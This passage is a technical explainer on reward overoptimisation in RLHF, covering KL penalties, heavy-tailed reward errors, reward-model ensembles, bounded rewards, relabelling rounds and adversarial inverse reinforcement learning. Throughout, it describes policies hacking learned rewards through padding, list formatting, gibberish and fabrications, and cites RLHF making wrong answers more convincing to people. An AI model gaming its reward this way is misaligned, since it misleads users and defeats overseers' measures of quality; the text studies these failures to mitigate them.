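Developers who prefer to put the penalty in the loss can use k2. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which studies language models that don't write strictly from left to right, compares k1, k2 and k3 there. It reports sudden spikes in the gradient with k3 and unchecked drift with k1. The spikes come from the exponential in k3. At a log-ratio of −10, k2 is 50 and k3 is about 22,000. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes a combination called k3+, which has the value of k3 and the gradient of k2.

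These results assume that the current policy generated the batch. After a few gradient steps this is no longer quite true, so every version becomes somewhat biased, including k1 in the reward.

### Whether the penalty improves the policy

Studies of RLHF disagree on how useful the KL penalty is. Gao and colleagues ran the most informative experiment, since they could measure a gold reward. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, varying the penalty coefficient. With larger coefficients, the KL divergence levelled off instead of growing throughout training, and the gold reward settled earlier. But at any given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty. They compare the effect to early stopping.

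At the same distance from the starting policy, the learned reward was higher with the penalty, so the gap between the learned and gold rewards was wider. The penalty may discourage changes that don't raise the learned reward, leaving more of the distance for changes that do, including those that exploit the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to PPO's other settings.

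Anthropic's *Training a helpful and harmless assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback*, by Bai and colleagues (2022), used a KL penalty coefficient of 0.001 and, according to Zheng and colleagues, found that the penalty had no significant effect. Zheng and colleagues used 0.05 and found the penalty critical for stability and for training longer.

| Study | Coefficient | What it examined | Finding |
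|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Several | Gold reward at a given KL divergence | No improvement |
| Bai and colleagues | 0.001 | Effect on RL training | Not significant |
| Zheng and colleagues | 0.05 | Stability over long runs | Critical |
| Singhal and colleagues | 0.04 and 0.12 | Convergence and simulated preferences | One of the two most important settings |

Differences in penalty size and in the measures used explain most of the conflict. At a distance of 20 nats, a coefficient of 0.001 subtracts 0.02 points of reward, which corresponds to a preference of 50.5% to 49.5% under the Bradley-Terry model. A penalty that small could hardly have had an effect, so we can't infer from the finding what a larger one would do. At the same distance, a coefficient of 0.05 subtracts a full point, which corresponds to a preference of 73% to 27%. Differences in reward scale could change this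 comparison, though probably not by a factor of 50.

Gao's result and Zheng's are also compatible. A penalty that works only as early stopping would look essential in any long run, because the penalised policy would stop moving near its peak and still be there after 10,000 steps, while an unpenalised one would have gone far past it. Zheng and colleagues did not compare their penalised policy with the best earlier checkpoint of an unpenalised one, a comparison that would show whether the penalty raises the peak. They say they aimed for stability more than final performance.

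In their comparison of several coefficients, the learned reward and the policy's distance from its starting point both increased as the penalty was loosened. All of the runs fluctuated at the beginning, so the penalty did not eliminate early instability. With the coefficient at 0.05, responses improved significantly while the KL divergence stayed almost at zero, which suggests that the policy could make the useful changes without moving far.

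Singhal and colleagues found that the KL coefficient and the batch size mattered most for stable convergence. Policies trained with a KL coefficient of 0.12 won only 43% to 45% of comparisons against policies trained with 0.04, and even larger coefficients kept training from converging. On WebGPT, the weaker penalty may have won partly because it produced longer answers, which the simulated judges may have favoured. But on RLCD the two policies wrote answers of similar length, 97 and 94 tokens, and the strongly penalised one still won only 43%, presumably because the penalty stopped it before it had made all the useful changes.

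A KL penalty can stabilise training even when there is nothing to exploit. Shah and colleagues also trained a model on number puzzles, which have checkable answers, using responses from policies up to 20 updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty but stable with a coefficient of 0.005, whether they used k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. So when a penalty prevents a run on a learned reward from failing, the cause may be better optimisation, less exploitation or both.

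Evidence conflicts on whether a KL penalty can improve the best policy or only make a good one easier to keep. Gao and colleagues found no such improvement, for one pair of model sizes and nearly default settings. Singhal and colleagues' experiments with a length-only reward suggest that a penalty can improve the best policy, since removing it lowered the win rate on all three datasets, though by only one point on Stack. But they did not compare the policies at equal KL divergence.

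### Why heavy-tailed errors defeat a KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that no KL penalty is enough for some kinds of error, depending on how quickly very large errors become rare. Errors are light-tailed if their probability falls at least exponentially with size, as in a normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly.

The argument is easiest to follow when the error *X* is independent of the true reward. Let *P*(*t*) be the probability that a response from the reference policy has an error above *t*.

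1. Build a new policy that usually writes what the reference policy would. With a small probability ε, it writes a response whose error is above *t*.
2. This raises the average learned reward by roughly ε*t* or more.
3. It costs about ε log(ε/*P*(*t*)) nats, because the policy makes responses with a total probability of *P*(*t*) about ε/*P*(*t*) times as common.
4. For a power law such as *P*(*t*) = 1/*t*³, the logarithm of 1/*P*(*t*) is only 3 log *t*. The gain grows in proportion to *t*, and the cost in proportion to log *t*.
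5. Now let *t* grow and set ε = 1/√*t*. The gain grows without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero.
6. The true reward stays exactly where it was, because choosing responses by their error reveals nothing about their quality.

With *P*(*t*) = 1/*t*³ for errors of at least 1, the numbers are:

| *t* | ε | Gain in learned reward | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
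| 100 | 0.1 | 15 | 1.06 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 150 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,500 | 0.03 | 0 |

Raising β doesn't help, because for any β, some policy further down the table gains more in learned reward than it loses to the KL penalty. A fixed limit on the KL doesn't help either, because however small the limit is, some policy within it has an enormous learned reward.

With normal errors, log(1/*P*(*t*)) grows like *t*²/2, faster than the gain. If the error had a standard deviation of 1, the policy in the first row would have a KL divergence of about 500 nats from the starting policy. Kwa and colleagues show that with light-tailed errors, the optimal policy's true reward can become arbitrarily high as the penalty weakens.

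They also searched for extreme scores in actual reward models and found the tails consistent with light-tailed error. They caution that heavy tails are common in real-world quantities and that future sources of reward may have them.

The theorem establishes only that such policies exist, and PPO would still have to find them. In the first row, the overrated responses have a total probability of one in a million, so with batches of 256, PPO would sample one about every 3,900 iterations. If the reward model's scores are bounded, the gain is bounded too. The result is better read as a warning about a few enormous errors than as a prediction for a typical run.

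Light-tailed reward errors don't make a KL limit safe in practice. In the earlier example of one fabrication among 1,000 responses, the largest error is only 2, yet a policy can write the fabrication every time at a KL divergence of 6.9 nats. Gao and colleagues note more generally that a small but well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. A budget large enough for useful learning may also allow any exploit that the reference policy already produces occasionally.

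### Chi-squared divergence and occupancy measures

Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies*, propose limiting a different quantity, the chi-squared divergence

χ² = Σ π(*y*)²/π_ref(*y*) − 1.

The χ² divergence averages the probability ratio, whereas KL divergence averages its logarithm, so χ² increases far more when a policy makes a very rare response common. For the three policies in the table above, χ² is 10,000, 100 million and a trillion. It rises much faster than the gain in learned reward, so a χ² penalty discourages such policies.

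The protection comes from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. For any quantity *Z* with a finite variance under the reference policy, moving to a new policy can change its average by at most

√(χ² × Var(*Z*)).

Suppose the learned and true rewards have a correlation of ρ under the reference policy, and measure both in standard deviations. The true reward is then ρ times the learned reward plus a remainder with variance 1 − ρ². Applying the inequality to the remainder gives

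gain in true reward ≥ ρ × (gain in learned reward) − √((1 − ρ²)χ²).

With a correlation of 0.8, a gain of 0.9 in learned reward at χ² = 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.12. This bound assumes nothing about the tails beyond finite variance, but at this correlation it is positive only when the learned gain exceeds 0.75 × √χ².

The bound is probably too loose to use directly for language models. A response that has become 20 nats more probable has a probability ratio of about 485 million, so an estimate of χ² from a few hundred responses would depend almost entirely on the one with the largest ratio. A penalty strong enough to keep the guarantee positive might also prevent most learning.

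The proposal also compares occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. A vehicle that turns left instead of right at one junction differs from its reference policy in a single action, but may spend the rest of the trip on roads that the reward was never fitted to. A penalty on action probabilities applies only at the turn, however long the vehicle stays on those roads. This difference matters less for text, where the state contains everything written so far and the per-token log-ratios add up to the log-ratio of the whole response.

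### Early stopping and fixed KL budgets

If the penalty works mainly as early stopping, a developer could leave it out, save checkpoints during training and keep one from before the decline. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, training without the penalty gave the same gold reward at each distance from the starting policy, with a smaller gap between the learned and gold rewards. Leaving it out also saves the computation that a penalised run uses after levelling off. But the policy keeps moving without a penalty, so the choice of checkpoint matters more.

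A fixed KL budget can mean ending the run at, say, 10 nats, or continuing to train while an adaptive coefficient holds the policy there. In the second case, the policy can replace changes from the starting policy that didn't raise the learned reward with changes that do. Singhal and colleagues saw something like this with a fixed coefficient. In the second half of training, the KL divergence usually fell as the penalty pulled the policy back towards its starting point. Two checkpoints at the same KL divergence can therefore differ in how heavily they exploit the reward model.

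The budget is also an average over prompts. A policy at 10 nats may have moved 10 nats on every prompt, or 100 nats on a tenth of them and not at all on the rest. If the reward model fails on one kind of question, the second pattern is more likely, and the average would not show it.

Some developers periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. Shah and colleagues note that such resets can close the performance gap between penalised and unpenalised training, which is useful when a program checks the answers. With a learned reward, resets remove the penalty's limit on total distance from the starting policy, because the reference moves with the policy, as the clip range does. Ten rounds with a KL coefficient (β) of 0.5 and a reset between rounds allow as much exploitation as a single long run at 0.05.

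## Making the learned reward harder to exploit

A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move, but the reward model still scores the same responses too high. Developers can also change the reward itself by combining several reward models, compressing extreme scores, or retraining the reward model on newer text. Some of these changes raise the peak of the true reward, so the best checkpoint is a better policy. Others only delay the fall after the peak, which leaves the best checkpoint about as good but makes it easier to identify. Many experiments report results only from the end of training, where the two effects look alike.

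### Ensembles and pessimistic scoring

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained on the same comparisons, usually with different random seeds. If the models make different mistakes, a response that one overrates will get ordinary scores from the rest.

PPO still needs a single number. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three rules for combining the scores:

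- the mean of the scores
- the minimum, so that the most pessimistic model decides
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ is a chosen weight (unrelated to GAE's lambda).

The table applies these rules to four invented responses, with five reward models and λ = 0.5.

| Response | True reward | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, ordinary answer | 2 | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
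| Excellent, unusual answer | 3 | 1.5, 2.5, 3.0, 3.5, 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.50 |
| Gibberish that one model overrates | 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 12 | 3.2 | 1.0 | −6.48 |
| Padded answer that all five overrate | 1 | 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.99 |

Among the first three responses, the gibberish has the highest mean score because one large error outweighs four sensible scores. Using the minimum score avoids the gibberish but also rejects the excellent answer, because the models score it differently. The variance penalty happens to select the best of the three. When the padded answer is included, all three rules select it.

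Taking the minimum also requires the models' scores to share a zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't provide. If one model's scores for a prompt are all 10 points lower than the others', the minimum always comes from that model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fix this by adding a small penalty during reward-model training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

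Coste and colleagues tested the rules in a setup like Gao's. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward and also labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In some experiments, they gave a quarter of the pairs the wrong label to imitate disagreement among human labellers. Each ensemble had five members, which differed only in the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training data. In the main runs, each member had 44 million parameters. PPO then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy for 3,000 steps, with a clip range of 0.2 and a GAE lambda of 0.95.

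Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty both reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, both stopped it without notably lowering gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to stop overoptimisation, which noticeably lowered the policy's final gold reward.

This worked because it discouraged the policy from moving towards responses on which the reward models disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance of the models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO trained on their mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty.

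Coste and colleagues mostly compare gold rewards at the end of training, where part of the ensembles' lead comes from a smaller fall in gold reward after its peak. Training of the single-model policy with the strong KL penalty may also have ended before that policy reached its peak. The results clearly show that pessimistic scoring delays the fall, but they are weaker evidence on whether it raises the peak.

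### Errors that every member shares

The padded answer in the table illustrates the main objection to ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this objection with PPO and human preference data. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times. This gave them 25 reward models for each task and model size.

The 3-billion-parameter reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out pairs of summaries, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. PPO increased the disagreement, especially with a weak KL penalty.

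The researchers then compared ensembles of five reward models that shared the same pretraining with ensembles of five that were pretrained separately. They used a larger reward model to score the resulting policies. When PPO trained on a single reward model, the larger model's score often fell while PPO's objective kept rising, and the same happened in many runs with shared pretraining. With separate pretraining, the score fell only for the smallest reward models, which had 220 million parameters. These ensembles also gave a better trade-off between the larger model's score and KL divergence, so they probably raised the peak score as well as delaying its fall.

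But the judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. When the researchers used PaLM 2, a general language model, to compare responses instead, they found more reward hacking.

Several exploits survived in every ensemble:

- On a task that rewarded helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of the responses in the preference data had this format.
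- Summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage they copied from the source also doubled.
- On a task that rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

Every member of each ensemble gave these changes higher rewards, so neither averaging the rewards nor penalising their variance would reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

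Shared errors limit the benefit of averaging reward models. Suppose each model's error has a variance of 1, half from a cause all the models share and half from causes of its own. Averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6, and no number of models can reduce it below 0.5. If the true reward also has a variance of 1, then by the regression formula for Goodhart's law, 50% of any gain in learned reward is real with one model, 62.5% with five, and at most 66.7% with any number.

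The two studies also differ on the best rule. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean was usually the best or close to it, and that the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. The pessimistic rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on summaries. Coste and colleagues' main reward models were much smaller still, and many of their runs used noisy labels, so each model in an ensemble probably made more errors that the others didn't share.

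Running five reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead gives one 1.3-billion-parameter reward model three output layers, and reports that this also mitigates overoptimisation under PPO. But the three outputs share the rest of the network, so they presumably share more errors than separately trained models would. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles whose members differed in small sets of extra weights throughout the network (LoRA) resisted reward hacking better than ensembles whose members differed only in the output layer.

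### Bounded rewards

Another approach keeps one reward model but limits how much PPO can gain from an extreme score. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a method called Preference as Reward (PAR). For each prompt, the reference policy writes a response with learned reward *r*_ref. If the current policy's response scores *r*, PPO receives

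σ(*r* − *r*_ref),

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new response to the reference one. With several reference responses, PAR averages these probabilities.

| Learned reward above the reference | Reward that PPO receives | Gain from one more point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
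| 2 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0002 |

Suppose a good answer scores 2 points above the reference and an exploit scores 8 points above it. On the original scale, moving from the reference to the good answer gains 2 points, and moving from the good answer to the exploit gains another 6. After the transformation, the first step gains 0.38 and the second gains only 0.12.

PAR also makes unreliable exploits less attractive. An exploit that scores 8 half the time and −2 otherwise averages 3 on the original scale, which is higher than an answer that always scores 2. After the transformation, the exploit averages 0.56, while the consistent answer scores 0.88.

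However, the transformation preserves the ranking of responses to the same prompt, so a reliable exploit still gets the highest reward. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy would still write the exploit every time. In theory, then, the sigmoid mainly delays exploitation.

PAR's sigmoid makes a KL penalty effectively stronger as the learned reward rises above the reference score, because each additional point of learned reward adds less to the transformed reward. Near the reference score, one point adds at most 0.25, so a KL coefficient of 0.005 has the same effect as a coefficient of 0.02 on the original reward scale. The equivalent coefficient is about 0.05 at 2 points above the reference and about 0.28 at 4 points above.

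Subtracting the reference score matters because the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary. If responses to a prompt initially scored around 6, a sigmoid of the raw score would have only a hundredth of its maximum slope there, and the policy would learn little from that prompt. In Fu and colleagues' tests, sigmoid-like functions gave higher win rates with this subtraction than without it. A single reference response worked about as well as ten.

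A bounded reward should also be easier for the critic to predict. If the only reward is one score between 0 and 1, the variance of the return can't exceed 0.25. Fu and colleagues prove a more general bound of 1/(1 − γ)². At their discount factor of 0.999, that bound is a million, which is too loose to explain the stability they observed.

### Nine ways to run PPO on the same preference data

Fu and colleagues compared PAR with seven other methods and unmodified PPO. They trained Gemma2-2B against a reward model that had been trained on UltraFeedback and picked the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs. PPO used a clip range of 0.2, a GAE lambda of 0.95 and a KL coefficient of 0.005. After one epoch, DeepSeek-V3 compared each policy with the supervised model it had started from, with an adjustment for response length.

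| Method | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Unmodified learned reward | 0.1% |
| Clipping to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% |
| Dividing by the running standard deviation, after subtracting the mean | 0.03% |
| Extra regularisation of the reward model | 0.0% |
| Separate outputs for length and quality, using only quality (ODIN) | 0.0% |
| Logarithm of a centred sigmoid | 47.6% |
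| Averaging the weights of five reward models (WARM) | 60.7% |
| Rescaling between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

With the unmodified reward, the policy ended up writing verbose, off-topic or incoherent text. When asked for help with a presentation on chip design, it strung together technical and aerospace terms that meant almost nothing. Training with ODIN, which tries to remove length bias from the reward, produced answers about four times as long as the starting model's. This result counts against ODIN in this setup, though the original method might do better with other data or settings.

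The two best methods both put the reward on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the KL penalty larger relative to the reward for the same coefficient. Some of their advantage may come from this stronger penalty. Fu and colleagues also found that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 with the unmodified reward reduced hacking and improved the win rate. A fairer comparison would tune the coefficient separately for each method.

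Fu and colleagues say that PAR has a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main benefit is delaying the policy's decline, so the exact stopping point matters less. In a second epoch, win rates declined with WARM and minimum-maximum rescaling but stayed fairly steady with PAR.

PAR may help because the reward model's probabilities tracked DeepSeek-V3's judgements only up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a score 1.4 points above the reference, and became less reliable beyond that. PAR gives PPO little extra reward for going past this range, but another reward model might become unreliable at a different point.

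The benefit also varied in tests on a second preference dataset. With Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1-8B, PPO collapsed on the unmodified reward, and even the learned reward eventually fell, while training with PAR stayed stable. Qwen3-4B didn't collapse with either reward. PAR generally helped less with GRPO, which has no critic, so some of its effect under PPO probably comes from a more stable critic rather than less exploitation. But with Llama under GRPO, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% on the unmodified reward and ended near 62% with PAR, so a more stable critic can't explain all of PAR's benefit.

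### Retraining on fresh labels

Fresh labels can provide information about what is wrong with a new exploit, which ensembles and bounded rewards do not. Developers sample pairs of responses from the current policy, ask people to compare them, retrain the reward model and run PPO again.

The timing matters because, in the earlier example, only one response in 1,000 contains the fabrication at the start of training, so labellers would rarely see it. Once the policy produces it 18% of the time, about 30% of pairs contain one response with the fabrication and one without. Labellers who recognise the fabrication will then provide plenty of evidence against it.

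Gao and colleagues use their PPO formula to predict the benefit of repeating this. Suppose *k* rounds cover a total distance *d*, with each round covering *d*/*k*. One round adds

(*d*/*k*)(α − β log(*d*/*k*)),

so *k* rounds add up to

*d*(α − β log *d* + β log *k*).

The gain over one long run of the same distance is β*d* log *k*. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances, measured as the square root of KL divergence, add up.

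With the earlier coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single run peaks at *d* = 4.48 with a true reward of 1.79. Four rounds over the same total distance would give a true reward of 4.28. The peak would also move to a distance of 17.9 and a true reward of 7.17, both four times the single-run values. In general, under this formula, using *k* rounds multiplies both values by *k*.

For a fixed *d*, the predicted reward grows without limit as the rounds become shorter, because each round restarts the formula where its slope is unrealistically steep. Gao and colleagues therefore expect the prediction to fail beyond some number of rounds. They also point out that relabelling leaves the α term unchanged, so it doesn't reduce the loss from ordinary noise.

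Aouad and colleagues' data bound suggests much smaller gains from adding labels alone. With σ = 1 and *p* = 0.01, going from 50,000 comparisons to 200,000 raises the bound from 3.72 to 4.07. But their proof assumes that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the rewards, and relabelling breaks this assumption because earlier labels have already steered the policy towards certain responses. If relabelling does much better than the bound suggests, the choice of responses to label must matter as well as the number of labels.

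### Four rounds of relabelling

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with PPO. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model provided preferences on 1,000 instructions. The learned reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. Each round had 6,000 PPO steps with a very small KL coefficient of 0.0001, and most settings had eight training runs.

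In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the supervised model kept a positive gold reward even at large KL divergences. They also reached a higher gold reward at a given KL divergence with each round, so fresh labels both raised the peak and delayed the fall. The improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

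Keeping all the labels from earlier rounds worked best. This also quadrupled the training data by the fourth round, and Gao and colleagues had already found that more data reduces overoptimisation. But reward models trained only on the latest round's labels, with no more data than in the first round, also improved substantially on the first round, so newer labels helped even when there weren't more of them.

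Restarting each round from the supervised model was the most reliable choice. When PPO continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and didn't recover, with average gold reward staying at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy. Retraining can make the reward model score an exploit low, but if the policy produces little else, PPO has few better responses to reinforce.

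The experiment doesn't directly test Gao's formula, because the best policies restarted in every round, so their distances didn't add up, and the growing dataset probably changed α and β. Levelling off after three rounds does fit Gao and colleagues' warning that the gain can't continue indefinitely. Small reward models may also have been close to the best they could do.

Combining the reward models from different rounds added little at 70 million parameters. At 160 million, averaging their scores and taking the minimum both worked nearly as well as keeping all the data. Averaging requires running every reward model during PPO, while keeping the data only requires training one reward model for longer.

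All of these labels came from a gold model that made the same judgements in every round. Human labellers may miss an exploit, as they did with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. Fu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF made incorrect responses more convincing to people. New labels could then confirm the error instead of correcting it.

### Adversarial training and uncertainty estimates

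In relabelling, PPO finds the exploits and people label them afterwards. In adversarial training of a reward model, a separate program searches before the main run for responses that the reward model scores highly but that are probably bad, and developers add these to the reward model's training data. If the search finds the errors that PPO would have found, this should raise the peak in the same way as fresh labels. However, it is hard to recognise bad responses without asking a person about each one. Disagreement within an ensemble is an obvious signal, but it misses errors that all the members share, such as the preference for lists.

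None of the PPO experiments above used an adversarially trained reward model, so its effect on the peak is inferred from the relabelling results.

Other methods use the reward model's uncertainty during PPO. Fu and colleagues describe two, but did not include them in their comparison. AdvPO optimises against pessimistic rewards within an estimated range of error, and PF-PPO, a 2025 method, discards responses whose scores seem unreliable. Eisenstein and colleagues object that estimates like AdvPO's cover only the uncertainty from a limited number of comparisons and leave out uncertainty about the features the reward model learned in pretraining. That second kind of uncertainty made a large difference in the ensemble experiments.

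## Rewards inferred from demonstrations

Demonstrations contain only good examples, without the rejected response that every comparison includes. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) therefore has to get its bad examples elsewhere, usually from the outputs of the policy it is training. The inferred reward depends on which outputs are used and on how the method chooses among the many rewards that explain the demonstrations equally well.

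### Potential-based shaping

Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Then replace the reward *r* with

*r̂*(*s*, *a*, *s'*) = *r*(*s*, *a*, *s'*) + γΦ(*s'*) − Φ(*s*),

where *s'* is the state that follows action *a* in state *s*. Over *T* steps, the discounted sum of the added terms is γ^*T* Φ(*s_T*) − Φ(*s*₀), because all the potentials in between cancel. If the potential is zero where the episode ends, every policy's return changes by the same amount, −Φ(*s*₀), so the best policy stays the best.

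A potential-based shaping term adds to the reward the discounted value of some function at the next state, minus its value at the current state. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) recount a 1999 proof by Ng, Harada and Russell in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It shows that these terms are the only additions guaranteed to preserve the best policy under all dynamics, the rules that determine which state follows each action. An optimal agent's demonstrations therefore can't reveal whether the inferred reward contains such a term.

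The added term can cause trouble when the dynamics change. Consider a robot that starts in cell A of this grid and has to reach cell C:

| A | B | C (goal) |
|---|---|---|
| D | E | F |

The true reward is −1 per move, without discounting. If the potential of each cell is minus the number of moves from there to the goal, A has −2, B has −1 and E has −2. Moving right from A then has a shaped reward of −1 + (−1) − (−2) = 0. The shaped reward is 0 for every move towards the goal and −2 for every move away from it.

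Suppose an IRL method has learned these values as a function of the cell and the action, and someone then builds a wall between B and C.

| Plan | True reward | Shaped reward, from cell and action | Shaped reward, from actual next cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wall: right, right | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| No wall: right, down, right, up | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| With wall: right, down, right, up | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| With wall: right, then push against the wall 99 times | −100 | 0 | −99 |

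Without the wall, all three rewards favour the direct route by 2 points. With the wall, the reward learned from cells and actions still gives 0 for moving right from B, although the robot no longer moves. The best policy for that reward pushes against the wall forever. The version that uses the actual next cell still favours the detour.

Fu, Luo and Levine's remedy is to make the learned reward depend only on the current state. They prove that only such rewards can be safe under all dynamics. They argue that IRL can recover the true reward up to a constant if that reward also depends only on the state and the environment links all its states. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

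To see why the links matter, suppose a robot on a chessboard must move to a neighbouring square at every step. Adding 5 to the reward on white squares and subtracting 5 on black ones barely changes any route's total reward, because the robot alternates between the colours. But a later robot that can stand still will stop on a white square and collect an extra 5 points per step.

### Maximum-entropy IRL and the entropy weight

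Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that the demonstrator chooses at random but favours better behaviour. When actions have predictable results, the probability of a trajectory τ (a whole sequence of states and actions) is

*p*(τ) = exp(*R*(τ)/α)/*Z*,

where *R*(τ) is the trajectory's total reward, α is the entropy weight, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Most papers set α to 1. The method then adjusts the reward to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. Each step raises the reward of the demonstrated trajectories and lowers the reward of the trajectories that the current model predicts. When the two sets match, the steps cancel and learning stops.

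This assumption converts the demonstrator's choice frequencies into differences in reward. If an expert takes route 1 in 90 of 100 demonstrations and route 2 in the other 10, the inferred reward gap between the routes is α × log 9. That is 2.2 points for α = 1 and 0.22 for α = 0.1, and both values fit the data equally well.

The choice of α matters when PPO later trains a policy on the inferred reward. The formula for the entropy-regularised optimum gives the optimal policy odds of exp(gap/α′) for route 1, where α′ is the entropy weight in this training. In the table, the designers are assumed to have inferred the reward with α = 1.

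| Entropy weight α′ during reuse | Route 1, if the expert took it 90 times in 100 | Route 1, if the expert took it 52 times in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 52% |
| 0.1 | Almost 100% | 69% |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% | 99.97% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

In the first case, a low weight may be an improvement, since the expert's ten trips along route 2 could have been mistakes. In the second, the routes may be equally good and the 52 due to chance. An entropy coefficient of 0.01, a common order of magnitude for PPO, turns that chance difference into a near-certain preference. It amplifies any small error in the inferred reward in the same way.

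Matching the two numbers is not quite enough when the policy makes several choices in a row, because maximum-entropy IRL includes the entropy of later choices in the return. PPO's usual entropy bonus applies only to the current choice, so it doesn't reward the policy for reaching states where many good options remain.

### Adversarial IRL step by step

In all but the smallest problems, nobody can compute *Z*, because it sums over every possible trajectory. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), Fu, Luo and Levine's method, estimates what it needs from the policy's own behaviour. It trains a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability that an action came from the expert and not from the policy:

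*D* = exp(*f*)/(exp(*f*) + π(*a* | *s*)).

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the current policy gives to the action, and *f* is a learned function. Training repeats four steps:

1. The current policy acts in the environment, and the program records its trajectories.
2. The discriminator trains on a mixture of these and the expert's trajectories, learning to tell them apart.
3. The program computes a reward of log *D* − log(1 − *D*) for each of the policy's actions.
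4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy on that reward. Fu, Luo and Levine used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO. Many later studies use PPO.

Substituting the formula for *D* into step 3 gives a reward of *f* − log π(*a* | *s*). So the reward for an action falls as the policy takes it more often. With *f* at −1:

| Policy's probability of the action | *D* | Reward |
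|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.79 | 1.30 |
| 0.37 | 0.50 | About 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.29 | −0.89 |

If the expert takes this action 37% of the time, training does not push the policy above that rate. Once the policy matches the expert everywhere, *D* is 0.5 for every action and *f* equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. Under maximum-entropy assumptions, that logarithm is also the expert's advantage function, which is a heavily shaped reward like the one in the grid.

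To remove the shaping, AIRL builds *f* from two networks:

*f* = *g*(*s*) + γ*h*(*s'*) − *h*(*s*).

The network *h* can absorb the shaping, which leaves *g* as a reusable reward. An earlier method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), uses a discriminator without this structure. Its output also settles at 0.5 everywhere, so no usable reward remains at the end of training.

The term −log π(*a* | *s*) in the reward amounts to an entropy bonus with a weight of 1, so adding PPO's own bonus of 0.01 hardly changes the total weight. But training a new policy on *g* alone with a bonus of 0.01 lowers the weight about a hundredfold, as in the table of routes.

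### Rewards that keep updating and rewards that stay frozen

During adversarial training, an exploit rarely lasts. Suppose the policy gets a high reward for spinning in a corner of the maze, because neither the expert nor any earlier policy has been there. The next batch contains many spins from the policy and none from the expert, so the discriminator learns to recognise them and their reward falls. This works like relabelling after every batch, without human labellers. However, the labels show only whether the policy or the expert produced the behaviour, not whether it was good, so a policy that finds a better route than the expert's also loses reward for it.

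Freezing the reward ends this correction. The discriminator was trained only to separate the expert from the policies produced during training, and nothing constrained its values elsewhere. A new policy starts from different weights and explores differently, so it may visit states that no earlier policy reached. If the frozen reward is too high in those states, PPO will reinforce visits to them throughout training.

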